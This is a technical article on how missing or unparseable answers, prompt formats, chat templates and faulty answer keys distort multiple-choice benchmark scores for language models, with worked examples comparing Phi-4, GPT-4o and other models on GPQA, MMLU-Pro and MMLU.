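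Saving responses makes it possible to find out later why an answer is missing. Epoch AI publishes logs for many of its own runs, including one of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond. The logs show each response, its score and its token count. A token count exactly at the limit suggests that the response was cut off, and a count of zero suggests an error or a block.

### The counting rules

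Once the evaluator has repeated failed requests, some answers usually remain missing. Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and U the number of responses without an extracted option, so that N = C + W + U. Each item has k options. There are three common ways to compute the score:

count as wrong: C / N

exclude: C / (C + W)

chance credit: (C + U/k) / N

Chance credit gives each missing answer the value of a blind guess, which is a quarter of a point with four options. An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a rule can report *bounds* instead. The score would be C/N if all the missing answers were wrong and (C + U)/N if all were right. The true score lies between these two, provided that the other answers were extracted correctly and every missing answer can be marked unambiguously as right or wrong.

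All these rules are versions of one formula:

score = (C + p · U) / N

p is the share of missing answers that the evaluator treats as correct. Counting them as wrong sets p to 0, chance credit sets it to 1/k, and the upper bound sets it to 1. Excluding them is the same as setting p to C/(C + W), the model's accuracy on the responses that the harness could parse. Exclusion therefore treats missing answers as if they were as accurate as the model's other answers, which is generous if missing answers are more common on hard questions.

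### How the rule can decide which model wins

In an invented example, two models take a test of 1,000 items with four options each. Model A gives 840 correct answers and 150 wrong ones, and 10 are missing. Model B gives 790 correct answers and 110 wrong ones, and 100 are missing.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 84.0% | 79.0% | A |
| Exclude | 84.8% | 87.8% | B |
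| Chance credit | 84.3% | 81.5% | A |
| Bounds | 84.0% to 85.0% | 79.0% to 89.0% | Undecided |

A leads by five points if missing answers count as wrong, but B leads by three if the evaluator excludes them. A's score changes by less than a point because it has few missing answers. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from B, whose bounds are ten points apart and contain A's whole range.

If the evaluator uses the same p for both models, they tie when 840 + 10p = 790 + 100p, which gives p = 50/90, or about 56%. B leads only if more than 56% of the missing answers are correct. Chance credit sets p at 25%, which puts A ahead. Exclusion puts B ahead because it is equivalent to setting p at about 85% for A and 88% for B.

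Reading B's 100 unparseable responses may be enough to show which model scores higher. If more than 60 of them clearly choose the correct option, B leads even if all ten of A's missing answers are also correct. If fewer than 50 do, A leads even if all ten of its own are wrong. If the number is from 50 to 60, someone also has to read A's ten responses. The reading takes one person perhaps an hour or two, far less than checking all 2,000 responses. If most of the missing responses stopped before reaching an answer, however, the evaluator has to run those items again with a higher output limit or accept that the ranking is uncertain.

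Even when the bounds don't overlap, they cover only the uncertainty from missing answers. Misreadings, wrong answer keys and the limited number of questions can shift the scores further.

### Chance credit, random guesses and exam corrections

Some harnesses pick a random option when they find none. On average, this adds U/k correct answers, the same as chance credit, but the result varies from run to run. The standard deviation of the number of lucky guesses is:

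√(U · (1/k) · (1 − 1/k))

For model B, the harness makes 100 guesses and gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. The score is usually between 80.7% and 82.3%, even though the model's responses are the same each time. Chance credit always gives 81.5%. Fixing the random seed makes the guesses repeatable, but the score still depends on which seed was chosen.

Randomly guessing the missing answers adds more noise to scores on small benchmarks. If 20 of GPQA Diamond's 198 answers are missing, the guesses give the score a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If 5% of the answers on MMLU-Pro are missing, the program makes about 600 guesses, but the standard deviation is less than a tenth of a point because the benchmark has more than 12,000 questions. Guesses also earn less credit on MMLU-Pro, since Wang and colleagues increased the number of options from four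 to ten, partly to make lucky guesses rarer. On average, 100 guesses add about 10 correct answers rather than 25.

Random guesses also complicate the study of individual answers, because they look like options the model chose unless the harness marks them. A researcher counting how often a model picks a particular distractor would count unmarked guesses too. Chance credit avoids this problem because it leaves the answer blank and changes only the total.

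Exams for people have a related practice called *correction for guessing*. Students lose a fraction of a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a blank, so blind guessing gains them nothing on average. Until 2016, the SAT, a US college admission test, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. The general formula is:

corrected score = (C − W/(k − 1)) / N

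Model A gets 79.0% under this formula and model B gets 75.3%. Both scores are lower than with chance credit, but the order is the same. If S is the score with chance credit, the corrected score equals (k · S − 1)/(k − 1). So the two methods always rank models identically when every item has the same number of options, but their scales differ. A model that guesses on every item scores about 25% with chance credit and about 0% with the correction.

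Unparseable responses are only partly comparable to blank exam answers. A student who leaves a question blank usually does so deliberately and knows how blanks are scored. A language model may have answered in a form that the harness couldn't read, and it has no information about the scoring unless the prompt explains it.

### What published evaluations do

Several recent evaluations count missing answers as wrong. *LEMON* lets its extractor return "INVALID" if a response has no clear answer, marks that response as incorrect and divides by the total number of items. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* uses the same rule. According to Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* documentation, the company asks each of the 198 questions five times and divides the number of correct answers by all 990 attempts, so an attempt with no extracted option lowers the score as much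 as a wrong answer does.

Wang and colleagues explain that MMLU-Pro's procedure ends with a random guess so that every response has an option. Their paper omits the step just before the guess in the published code, which searches for the last standalone capital letter. Someone who rebuilds the procedure from the paper will therefore make more random guesses than someone who runs the code, and may get a different score from the same responses.

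Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *MRAG-Bench*, use a longer procedure for 1,353 multiple-choice questions about images. Their program looks for an option's letter, then for its text, and then asks GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract the answer. If that also fails, the program picks an option at random. But the instructions allow GPT-3.5 Turbo to output only A, B, C or D, with no way to report a missing answer, so it may sometimes guess before the program reaches the random pick.

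Replacing unreadable answers with random guesses can also hide a serious fault, because a model whose answers were all correct but unreadable would score about the same as one that understood nothing. In MRAG-Bench, the weakest model, OpenFlamingo, scored 26.83% without extra information, close to the chance level of 24.83%. Unreadable answers are probably not the main explanation, since Hu and colleagues report that their answer-extraction patterns rarely failed. If unreadable answers count as wrong instead, a model with only unreadable answers scores zero, and the evaluator will notice that something is broken.

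*Ollama-MMLU-Pro*, chigkim's adaptation of the MMLU-Pro program for people who run models on their own computers, avoids this problem by reporting more numbers. It keeps the original random guesses, but it also reports how many it made, how many were correct, and an adjusted score without them, C/(C + W). A reader can use the other reported figures to calculate C, W and U and apply any other rule.

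Evaluators sometimes exclude items because part of the test didn't run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, because of infrastructure issues. Counting the 23 missing problems as all failed or all solved gives bounds 4.6 percentage points apart. Excluding them is reasonable if the infrastructure issues were unrelated to the problems' difficulty, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether they were.

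### Should a knowledge test penalise the wrong format?

One argument for counting missing answers as wrong is that following the format is part of the task. The sample GPQA prompt in Inspect, for example, includes an easy formatting instruction, and a model that writes three paragraphs without giving the letter has not followed it. Many programs that use language models also need the output in a fixed form. Similarly, in human exams, a machine that reads answer sheets gives no points for a correct answer written in the margin.

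The opposing argument is that a score should measure what the benchmark is supposed to measure. People read a GPQA Diamond result as a measure of a model's scientific ability, and a missing letter is weak evidence about that. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* documentation makes this argument for a benchmark on measurements in medical images, where the answers are numbers rather than options. If a model measures correctly but writes the numbers in an unexpected form, the strict pattern counts the response as a miss, so the score mixes measurement errors with formatting errors.

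On a task that involved measuring tumours and lesions, MedVision's strict pattern rejected 23.0% of 43,938 responses from 18 models. It rejected 85% of the responses from Llama 3.2 11B, so that model could have scored at most 15% under the strict rule. MedVision now has a second language model read every response and publishes two versions of each report, one using the strict pattern and one using the more flexible reading. The gap between them is an estimate of how much formatting contributed to the apparent failures. The estimate depends on the second model reading the responses correctly, and such a model may assign an answer to a response that has none.

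The argument that format is part of the task is weak if the prompt never asked for a format. This may matter in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, which selected 115 problems on which small models had done better than large ones and tested seven models on them with different prompts. The ordinary prompt for multiple-choice questions contained only "Question:", the question and "Answer:". A second prompt asked for just the letter and a one-sentence explanation. Across all the problems, including some that were not multiple-choice, the large models scored 40.2% with the ordinary prompts and 66.5% with the brief ones.

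The paper concludes that long responses had led the large models into errors. That may be true, but the brief prompt for multiple-choice questions also told the models to give a letter, which makes answers easier to extract, so part of the gain may come from fewer missing answers. The paper doesn't report the miss rate for each prompt, so readers can't separate the two effects. The 512-token limit may also have cut off some responses, though probably only a minority, since the median response from the large models was 197 tokens. The paper's manual check of its patterns is reassuring overall but doesn't show whether they worked equally well with both prompts.

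The right rule depends on the purpose of the score. The strict score is relevant if a company wants to connect the model to software that accepts only a letter. To support a claim about what the model knows, the evaluator should first use a better extraction rule to recover as many clearly stated answers as possible. If a response contains no choice, counting it as wrong is usually safer than excluding it.

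### Why exclusion rewards missing answers

If unparseable responses are excluded from scoring, a model that answers one question correctly and refuses the other 999 scores 100%. Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 four-option items right. Its developers then train it to decline when it is unsure, and it declines 250 items, of which it would have answered 50 correctly and 200 wrongly. It now has 650 correct answers and 100 wrong ones.

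| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Exclude | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| Chance credit | 70.0% | 71.3% |

Exclusion raises the model's score by almost 17 points, although its ability hasn't changed. In general, exclusion raises the score whenever a model declines items on which it would do worse than its average. With chance credit, declining raises the score only if the model would do worse than chance on those items. In the example, it would have got 20% of them right, slightly below the chance level of 25%, so its score rises a little. If missing answers count as wrong, declining never raises the score.

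Exclusion can also inflate a score without any change in the model's behaviour. Suppose a test has 800 easy items, of which a model gets 95% right, and 200 hard ones, of which it gets half right. Its accuracy is 86%. If the token limit cuts off the responses to 100 of the hard items, and the model would have got half of those right too, 810 correct and 90 wrong answers remain. Excluding the missing answers raises the score to 90%, and counting them as wrong lowers it to 81%. An evaluator can compare two models on only the items that both answered. This removes one source of unfairness, but those items may still be easier than the full test.

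There are good reasons to reward a model for declining when it doesn't know. In medicine, a wrong answer may do more harm than no answer. But an evaluator who wants to measure this should tell the model that it may decline and set an explicit penalty for wrong answers, as in exams with a correction for guessing. The evaluator can also report accuracy on the answered items together with *coverage*, the share of items the model answered, (C + W)/N. In the earlier example, model A has 84.8% accuracy at 99% coverage, and model B has 87.8% at 90%. Whether B's higher accuracy makes up for its lower coverage depends on how much a missing answer matters to the user.

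## How parsing and prompt format affect GPT-4 and the smaller Phi models

Missing answers change a ranking only if they lower some models' scores more than others'. Small models may follow formatting instructions less reliably than large ones, and a strict parsing rule would then put them at a disadvantage. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4 models with Microsoft's Phi models is a useful way to check this. Most Phi models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, yet Microsoft reports scores for them close to those of far larger models.

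### Small open models from 2023

Khatun and Brown (2024) report the most pessimistic result on small models in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. They tested 26 open models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and concluded that 65% did not understand the task and only four properly selected an option. Their list of models dates from November 2023 and includes Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B, but no Phi model, so the study is at most indirect evidence about Phi.

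The test used 885 statements, ranging from plain facts to conspiracy theories and stereotypes. The models had to say whether each statement was true by replying with only the letter for "Yes", "No", "Unsure / Depends" or "Prefer not to answer". Base models also got eight solved examples. Khatun and Brown checked whether the models chose an option at all, and left the correctness of the answers for later work.

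Thirteen models answered A almost every time, although A stood for "Yes", which was the right answer for only about 5% of the statements. When the researchers shuffled the options, 11 of the 13 kept choosing the letter A, whatever it now stood for. Such responses are easy to parse, so on a benchmark with evenly spread keys, these models would have a miss rate of zero but score only about 25%. For six other models, the researchers' script usually could not extract an answer. Some of them listed all the options without choosing one, and the base models tended to invent further questions. The four models that did well were all versions of Mistral 7B.

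The 65% figure comes from a different measurement, in which 17 of the 26 models gave the four letters a combined probability of practically zero as the first token. Khatun and Brown take this as a sign that a model doesn't understand the task, but one of the 17, Zephyr 7B, is also one of the four models that properly selected an option in their written answers. The 65% therefore partly reflects a weakness of label-probability scoring for chat models, which may start with a phrase instead of a letter.

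Khatun and Brown also checked 1,809 of the script's results by hand. Of the 728 responses in which the script found no answer, 721 were indeed invalid, so a better rule would have recovered very little. Of the 1,081 answers it extracted, 86 (8%) were wrong extractions, which were therefore a bigger problem than missed answers. Khatun and Brown also tried ChatGPT as an extractor, but it was right only 66% of the time.

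Later small models, including the Phi models, have done better, but losses can differ greatly between models of similar size. In the comparison by Molfese and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini lost less than a point when text patterns replaced xFinder, whereas Mistral 7B lost five points with chain-of-thought prompts.

### Phi-4 and GPT-4o on simple-evals

Microsoft released Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, in December 2024. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Aneja and colleagues (2024) compare it with several models, including GPT-4o, which served as its teacher during training. They used the prompts and extraction rules of OpenAI's simple-evals for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and an internal Microsoft framework for the other two benchmarks in the table. IFEval measures how strictly a model follows instructions, including those about format, and is not a multiple-choice test.

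| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 84.8% | 56.1% | 70.4% | 63.0% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 77.9% | 31.2% | 51.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 79.9% | 42.9% | 63.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 49.1% | 64.4% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.8% | 40.9% | 63.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 84.8% |

Surprisingly, Phi-4 beats GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, 56.1 to 50.6, a lead of 11 of the 198 questions. For missing answers to explain the whole lead, the extraction rule would have had to miss about 10% of GPT-4o's right answers and none of Phi-4's, since 50.6 is 90% of 56.1. The table of scores doesn't include miss rates, so we can't tell from it whether this happened, but the IFEval results make it unlikely. Phi-4 follows instructions less strictly than GPT-4o, and Abdin and colleagues name formatting requirements as one of its weaknesses.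 A strict rule would probably have lowered Phi-4's score more than GPT-4o's.

Chance is a more serious concern, because with 198 questions each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a lead of 5.5 points could be partly luck. Epoch AI's *Phi-4*, a page that compares the model with its competitors, also shows Phi-4 ahead, with 56% against 48% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The page's MMLU scores, 85% for Phi-4 and 88% for GPT-4o, match Microsoft's figures so closely that they may come from developers' reports rather than new tests.

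A footnote in the Phi-4 report does address format, but for a different model and different benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.3% on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 78.9% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, while its developer, Meta, reports 77% and 88%. Abdin and colleagues suggest that simple-evals has "a strict formatting requirement" that Llama models have particular trouble following. Neither benchmark is multiple-choice, and the footnote includes no claim that Llama's MMLU or GPQA scores are too low. Meta's tests may also have differed in other ways that explain the gap.

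Staff of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard described a similar problem in a discussion on the leaderboard's forum, *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. They explained that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 chat models gave good answers to mathematics problems, but the harness marked them wrong because they did not copy the format of the solved examples. The staff defended this scoring, saying that a good model should be able to follow the examples.

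A model can score well on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and still habitually answer in a format that a particular harness can't parse. Llama 3.3 has the highest IFEval score in the table, yet it is the model that Microsoft suspects of losing points over format. The only sure way to find such formatting problems is to read the responses that scored zero.

Training may teach a model a test's answer format along with its subject matter. After the first stage of its chat training, Phi-4 scored 47.3% on GPQA Diamond and 61.9% on MMLU-Pro. Microsoft then trained it on pairs of better and worse continuations, including 132,859 examples from multiple-choice questions, and the scores rose to 56.1% and 70.4%. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 66.2% to 63.0% over the same period, so the gains don't come from a general improvement in following instructions.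 Some of them could come from more consistent final answers on multiple-choice questions. Comparing miss rates before and after this training would show how much.

### Phi-4's 20.8 on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Phi-4 appears to do far worse on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Microsoft's results. The online model summary *phi 4* reports leaderboard scores of 20.8 on GPQA, 47.6 on MMLU-Pro and 5.9 on IFEval, and attributes the difference to how the harnesses format their prompts. In *I Don't Understand This Model*, Hugging Face forum user phil111 quotes rounded versions of the MMLU-Pro and IFEval scores and suspects that the IFEval score comes from a faulty evaluation. Prompt format is a plausible cause of the low IFEval score, but it explains at most part of the multiple-choice results.

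The largest part of the GPQA gap is a matter of units. The leaderboard rescales each score so that blind guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100:

displayed score = 100 · (raw accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Hugging Face publishes the raw and rescaled scores side by side, so readers can check the formula. For example, Calcium-Opus-14B-Elite has a raw accuracy of 37.4% on GPQA, where the chance level is 25%, and the formula gives its displayed score of 16.6. On MMLU-Pro, where the chance level is 10%, its raw accuracy of 53.0% becomes 47.8. The formula is the same as the correction for guessing in human exams, except that the leaderboard sets negative results to 0.

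Inverting the formula converts Phi-4's GPQA score of 20.8 to a raw accuracy of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.208, or 40.6%. Its MMLU-Pro score of 47.6 converts to 52.8%.

| | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's result | 56.1% | 70.4% |
| Leaderboard, displayed score | 20.8 | 47.6 |
| Leaderboard, raw accuracy | 40.6% | 52.8% |
| Apparent gap | 35.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Gap in raw accuracy | 15.5 points | 17.6 points |

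Rescaling thus accounts for more than half of the apparent gap on GPQA and about a quarter of it on MMLU-Pro.

The two GPQA results also come from different sets of questions. Microsoft used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The raw scores in Hugging Face's table differ by multiples of 0.084 percentage points, which implies a test of 1,192 questions. That is the combined size of GPQA's Diamond (198), main (448) and extended (546) versions. Each larger version contains the smaller ones, so the leaderboard apparently counts every Diamond question three times.

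The choice of questions can't plausibly explain the remaining 15.5 points. A raw accuracy of 40.6% means 484 correct answers out of 1,192. If Phi-4 had also answered 56.1% of the Diamond questions correctly on the leaderboard, that would be 111 questions, each counted three times, for 333 correct answers. It would then have only 151 correct answers among the other 598, or 25%, which is no better than blind guessing on the GPQA questions outside Diamond.

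Much of the remaining gap must therefore come from the scoring method or the prompt. Hugging Face lists the measure for GPQA as "acc_norm" with no solved examples, and for MMLU-Pro as "acc" with five. These are lm-eval's names for probability scores, which don't let the model reason before it answers, whereas the simple-evals prompt tells it to think step by step. Being unable to reason is a considerable handicap for a model that Microsoft trained heavily on worked solutions.

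Phi-4 can't have lost any points on the leaderboard's GPQA and MMLU-Pro tests through unparseable responses, although its IFEval score makes that seem the most natural explanation. Those tests use probability scoring, which returns an option for every item.

Other models lost points in the same way. In *Why is there a difference in the evaluation benchmarks*, diegottt asked why Qwen 2.5 14B scored 45.5 on GPQA according to its developer but 9.62 on the leaderboard. The 9.62 corresponds to a raw accuracy of 32.2%. Microsoft measured 42.9% for this model on simple-evals, a gap of 10.7 points, while the gap for Phi-4 is 15.5 points. Phi-4 leads Qwen by 13 points on simple-evals and by 8 on the leaderboard. The highest raw GPQA accuracy in Hugging Face's table is 47%, which suggests that the leaderboard's GPQA test was hard for all the models.

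### Chat templates and stop markers

IFEval is different because the harness scores text that the model has written, and neither rescaling nor probability scoring can explain the gap between 63.0 and 5.9. A more likely cause is the *chat template*, the set of special markers that separates a user's message from the model's reply. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4 Model Card*, the model works best with prompts in its chat format. If a harness leaves out the template, a chat model may continue the prompt as if it were a document.

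In *Question*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, a user asks why the same model appears twice, with IFEval scores of 41 and 75. The leaderboard's staff replied that the lower-scoring run had not used the chat template. Another participant had noticed that the model's other scores matched. A wrong template can therefore sharply lower scores on a test of written responses and leave multiple-choice results nearly unchanged, at least if the harness takes those results from probabilities.

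Phi-4's template and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also contained errors when Microsoft released the model. Unsloth, which develops software for training language models, found that the template always opened a new reply, even when the software had not asked for one. Unsloth reported that its corrected version did at least as well as the official one on the leaderboard. Willison's *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* links the errors to stray end markers that had appeared after the model's responses. In *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, gugarosa proposed the corrections on behalf of Microsoft, and the company ran extra tests to make sure the model lost no ability.

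One of these changes seems to have created a new problem. In July 2026, a proposal called *Restore … as a stop token in generation_config* reported that Phi-4 can now fail to stop after a correct answer, because its settings list only one of the two markers that should end a response. If a response to a multiple-choice question gives "Answer: B" and then continues with an invented question and its answer, a rule that takes the first match still returns B, but one that takes the last match returns the answer to the invented question. Two evaluators could get different scores for the same model with the same prompt if one of them downloaded it before the settings changed.

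### Prompt wording in the Phi-3 report

Much smaller changes to a prompt can also affect results. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), published by Microsoft, mentions in a footnote that putting "##" before the question noticeably improved Phi-3-mini's scores on many benchmarks. These characters mark a heading in Markdown, a text-formatting syntax. The report doesn't give the size of the improvement or a reason for it. Phi-3-mini's training data may have included many exercises with such headings, or the heading may have made the model more likely to answer in the expected form.

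Microsoft left the "##" out of its published tests. It ran all models through the same internal tool and did not tune the prompts for its own models. That was the fairer choice, since tuning would have given them an advantage unrelated to knowledge. But a common prompt isn't neutral. The original wording evidently suited Phi-3-mini less well than another would have, and the same may be true of its competitors.

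The Phi-3 and Phi-4 reports include some of the same models, which allows a comparison of two Microsoft test set-ups. The Phi-3 report ran MMLU with five solved examples, and the Phi-4 report used simple-evals, which gives no examples and requires a fixed answer format.

| Model | MMLU, five solved examples | MMLU, simple-evals |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 (14B) | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.2% | 81.8% |

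On MMLU, Phi-3 is slightly ahead with solved examples, but GPT-4o mini leads by almost four points on simple-evals. Microsoft may have tested different versions of the models, but GPT-4o mini scored almost the same in both reports on GPQA (41.1% and 40.9%) and MMLU-Pro (62.8% and 63.4%), where the Phi-3 report also used chain-of-thought prompts without solved examples. The change on MMLU is therefore more likely to come from the prompt than from the model, and it is large enough to change which model scores higher.

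The Phi-3 report also contains a result that looks like a parsing failure. On GPQA with a chain-of-thought prompt and no examples, Phi-3.5-mini scored 27.2% and Mistral 7B scored 15.6%, although random guessing should give 25%. Mistral's score is about three standard errors below that level if the test had 198 questions, and more if it was longer. If Mistral was guessing and the parsing rule missed some of its answers, the rule missed about 38% of them. Particularly tempting distractors could also push a model below chance, so confirming a parsing failure would require checking the responses. Still, most of the gap between the two models may well come from a difference in answer format, which here favours the Phi model.

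Rerunning an evaluation can't distinguish a parsing failure from a real inability to solve the problems, because the second run applies the same extraction rule and would repeat either result. In *phi-3-small-128k MATH Lvl 5 is 0*, huu-ontocord suspected a formatting problem when a version of Phi-3-small scored zero on the hardest problems in MATH. The leaderboard's staff ran the evaluation again, got the same numbers and suggested that the problems might be too difficult. That may be right, although *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives Phi-3-small 34.6% on MATH as a whole.

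### Miss rates and independent checks for newer models

Recent figures suggest that a careful evaluator can keep missing answers rare, even with small models. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, from October 2026, tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on MMMLU in six languages. The models included versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, but not Phi. The prompt instructed them to start with exactly one letter and then justify it briefly. Of the 345,600 responses, 1.5% had no extractable option. No model's rate exceeded 4.2%, and rates by question language ranged from 0.9% to 2.3%.

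The study counted missing answers as wrong, which gave an average accuracy of 52.3%. Excluding them raises it to 53.0%. This difference is small compared with the gap between the best model, Qwen 2.5 14B (65.3%), and the weakest, Mistral 7B (36.3%). But it could easily reverse the order of Qwen 2.5 7B (56.5%) and Qwen3 8B (56.2%) if only one of them had missing answers.

The miss rate was low partly because the researchers added a rule after comparing the extracted answers with human readings. The two patterns they had planned to use found an option in 94.1% of the responses. The new rule covered another 4.3%, which had only the letter on the first line. Without this rule, the miss rate would have been almost 6%.

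Qwen3 8B caused a much bigger problem. By default, it reasons before answering, and the study allowed only 256 tokens per response, so two-thirds of its responses ended mid-reasoning. The researchers switched the reasoning off and generated all of its responses again. Had they kept the first set, Qwen3 8B would probably have come last or close to it, and the miss rate over all ten models would have been about 8% instead of 1.5%. Newer models state their answers more reliably, but those that reason first need a much higher token limit to avoid parsing failures.

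There is no comparable table of miss rates for the largest models, but there is an indirect check. Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for the same models. If one side's harness had failed to read many answers, the two scores should differ.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
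| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

The differences between the published scores and Epoch AI's range from −2.7 to +2.8 points, and none is statistically significant. Mistral Large's published score comes from another evaluator, whose result the company endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers published themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, by 1.4 points on average. The developers may have used better-adapted prompts or chosen a favourable run, but with eight models the pattern could also be chance.

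Agreement of this kind rules out only large failures. With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the test would be unlikely to detect a difference of less than 4 to 6 points, so a harness that missed 2% of a model's answers would pass. It would also pass if both harnesses failed on the same responses. Epoch AI included only the best model it had tested from each developer, which leaves out the small models for which format has mattered most.

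A miss rate of 1 or 2% matters more as scores rise. The best GPQA Diamond result that Epoch AI lists is 97%, or about six wrong answers out of 198. If an extraction rule missed 1.5% of that model's responses, or about three, those misses could account for half of its apparent errors.

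## Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions

If a model gets 192 of 198 questions right, some of its six errors may be due to flaws in the benchmark. An item is *faulty* if its key is wrong, none of its options is correct, or it is ambiguous. An item is *ambiguous* if it has several defensible answers or is too unclear to have a single one.

### Five kinds of faulty item

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the faults found in MMLU into five kinds. The last column of the table gives the paper's estimate of the share of questions in the whole test set with each kind of fault. These estimates add up to 6.49%.

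| Fault | Definition | Example from MMLU | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | One option is correct, but the key is another | The key to a question on preventing future Ebola outbreaks is to send EU and US army teams to West Africa. In the quiz it came from, the answer is to rebuild medical infrastructure and train staff. | 1.42% |
| No correct option | Every option is wrong | The correct option in a psychology question was 0.12, which turned into 0.42 in copying. | 0.62% |
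| Several correct options | More than one option answers the question | In a logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C counts as right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong. | 1.54% |
| Unclear question | The wording is confusing or lacks necessary information | "All things that are spoiled are inedible. Timothy is spoiled. So, Timothy is inedible." No question follows. | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | The options are garbled, too similar or irrelevant | An astronomy question gives 10¹⁶ as 1016. | 0.44% |

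In the logic example, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", so both formulas state that F and L are true and C is false. The brackets make no difference, so a logician would have to guess which formula the answer key lists as correct.

*Miskeyed* items, which have a wrong key, make up only about a fifth of the estimated total of faulty items. They are the only ones that changing a letter in the answer file can fix. If an item has several correct options, the harness could accept any of them. The other faulty items need new wording or new options, or the benchmark has to drop them.

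Faulty items are hard to notice in a model's responses because most models choose an option even when none is correct. Góral and Wiśnios (2024), in *When All Options Are Wrong*, gave models addition problems with two options, both wrong. Without a hint that the answer might be missing, GPT-4o gave the true sum or pointed out the problem only 7% of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B did so 55% of the time. Fifty human volunteers caught two out of three such problems on average. Newer models may object more often, but an objection usually scores zero. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, suggest that models may also answer ordinary multiple-choice items by picking the option that seems least wrong instead of one that is clearly right.

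### Hard items and good distractors

A low score on an item is weak evidence that the item is faulty, because few test-takers answer a hard item correctly even when it has only one correct option and the key is right. A good distractor may be nearly right, but an expert can say why it is wrong. In the earlier example of a traveller who developed jaundice a month after eating raw shellfish, hepatitis B is a good distractor because it also causes jaundice but does not spread through food. If the question left out the shellfish, hepatitis A and B would both be defensible, and the item would be ambiguous even with the same options and key.

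Some wrong keys are easy to confirm. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example "Which cranial nerve is associated with chewing?", where the key was the ninth nerve, which is involved in taste and swallowing. The correct answer was among the options: the fifth nerve, which controls the chewing muscles.

Other cases are harder to judge. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes 107 medical questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. In one of them, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the answer key said to check the pulse. Two of that question's options were also missing part of their text. When all the models agree on an answer that differs from the key, an expert should review the item. But the models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data, so the paper presents the 107 questions as candidates for review,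 not confirmed errors.

Experts can't always settle whether an answer key is wrong. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two clinicians answered each of 319 questions from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing examination. When both disagreed with the key, the researchers could not tell whether the key was wrong, the question was too hard for the clinicians, or the clinicians had followed British practice on a question that assumed American practice.

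The questions in that study were also unusually likely to be faulty, because the researchers chose them so that a GPT-4 model would match the key only 20% of the time. For example, suppose 3% of a benchmark's items are miskeyed, and a model gets 90% of the other items right but never matches a wrong key. The model is marked wrong on about 13 of every 100 items, and nearly a quarter of those are miskeyed.

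### How experts checked 5,700 MMLU questions

Gema and colleagues first had 14 experts check 3,000 MMLU questions from 30 subjects. The 2025 revision of their study covers 5,700 questions, 100 chosen at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Molfese and colleagues used the resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, to compare extraction methods.

The annotators went through the same checks in the same order for every item:

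1. Is the question clear, and does it contain all the necessary information?
2. Are the options clear?
3. Is exactly one option correct?
4. Is that option the key?

An item gets only the fault label for the first check it fails. A question that is unclear and has a wrong key therefore counts only as unclear, so the 1.42% for wrong keys is probably a slight underestimate.

To verify a key, the annotators searched the web for the exact question. If they found it on a credible site, they decided for themselves whether to accept the answer given there. Otherwise they looked for evidence in textbooks, on government websites or from bodies such as the World Health Organization. If they were still unsure, they marked the item as needing more expertise. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' biases may still have affected the labels.

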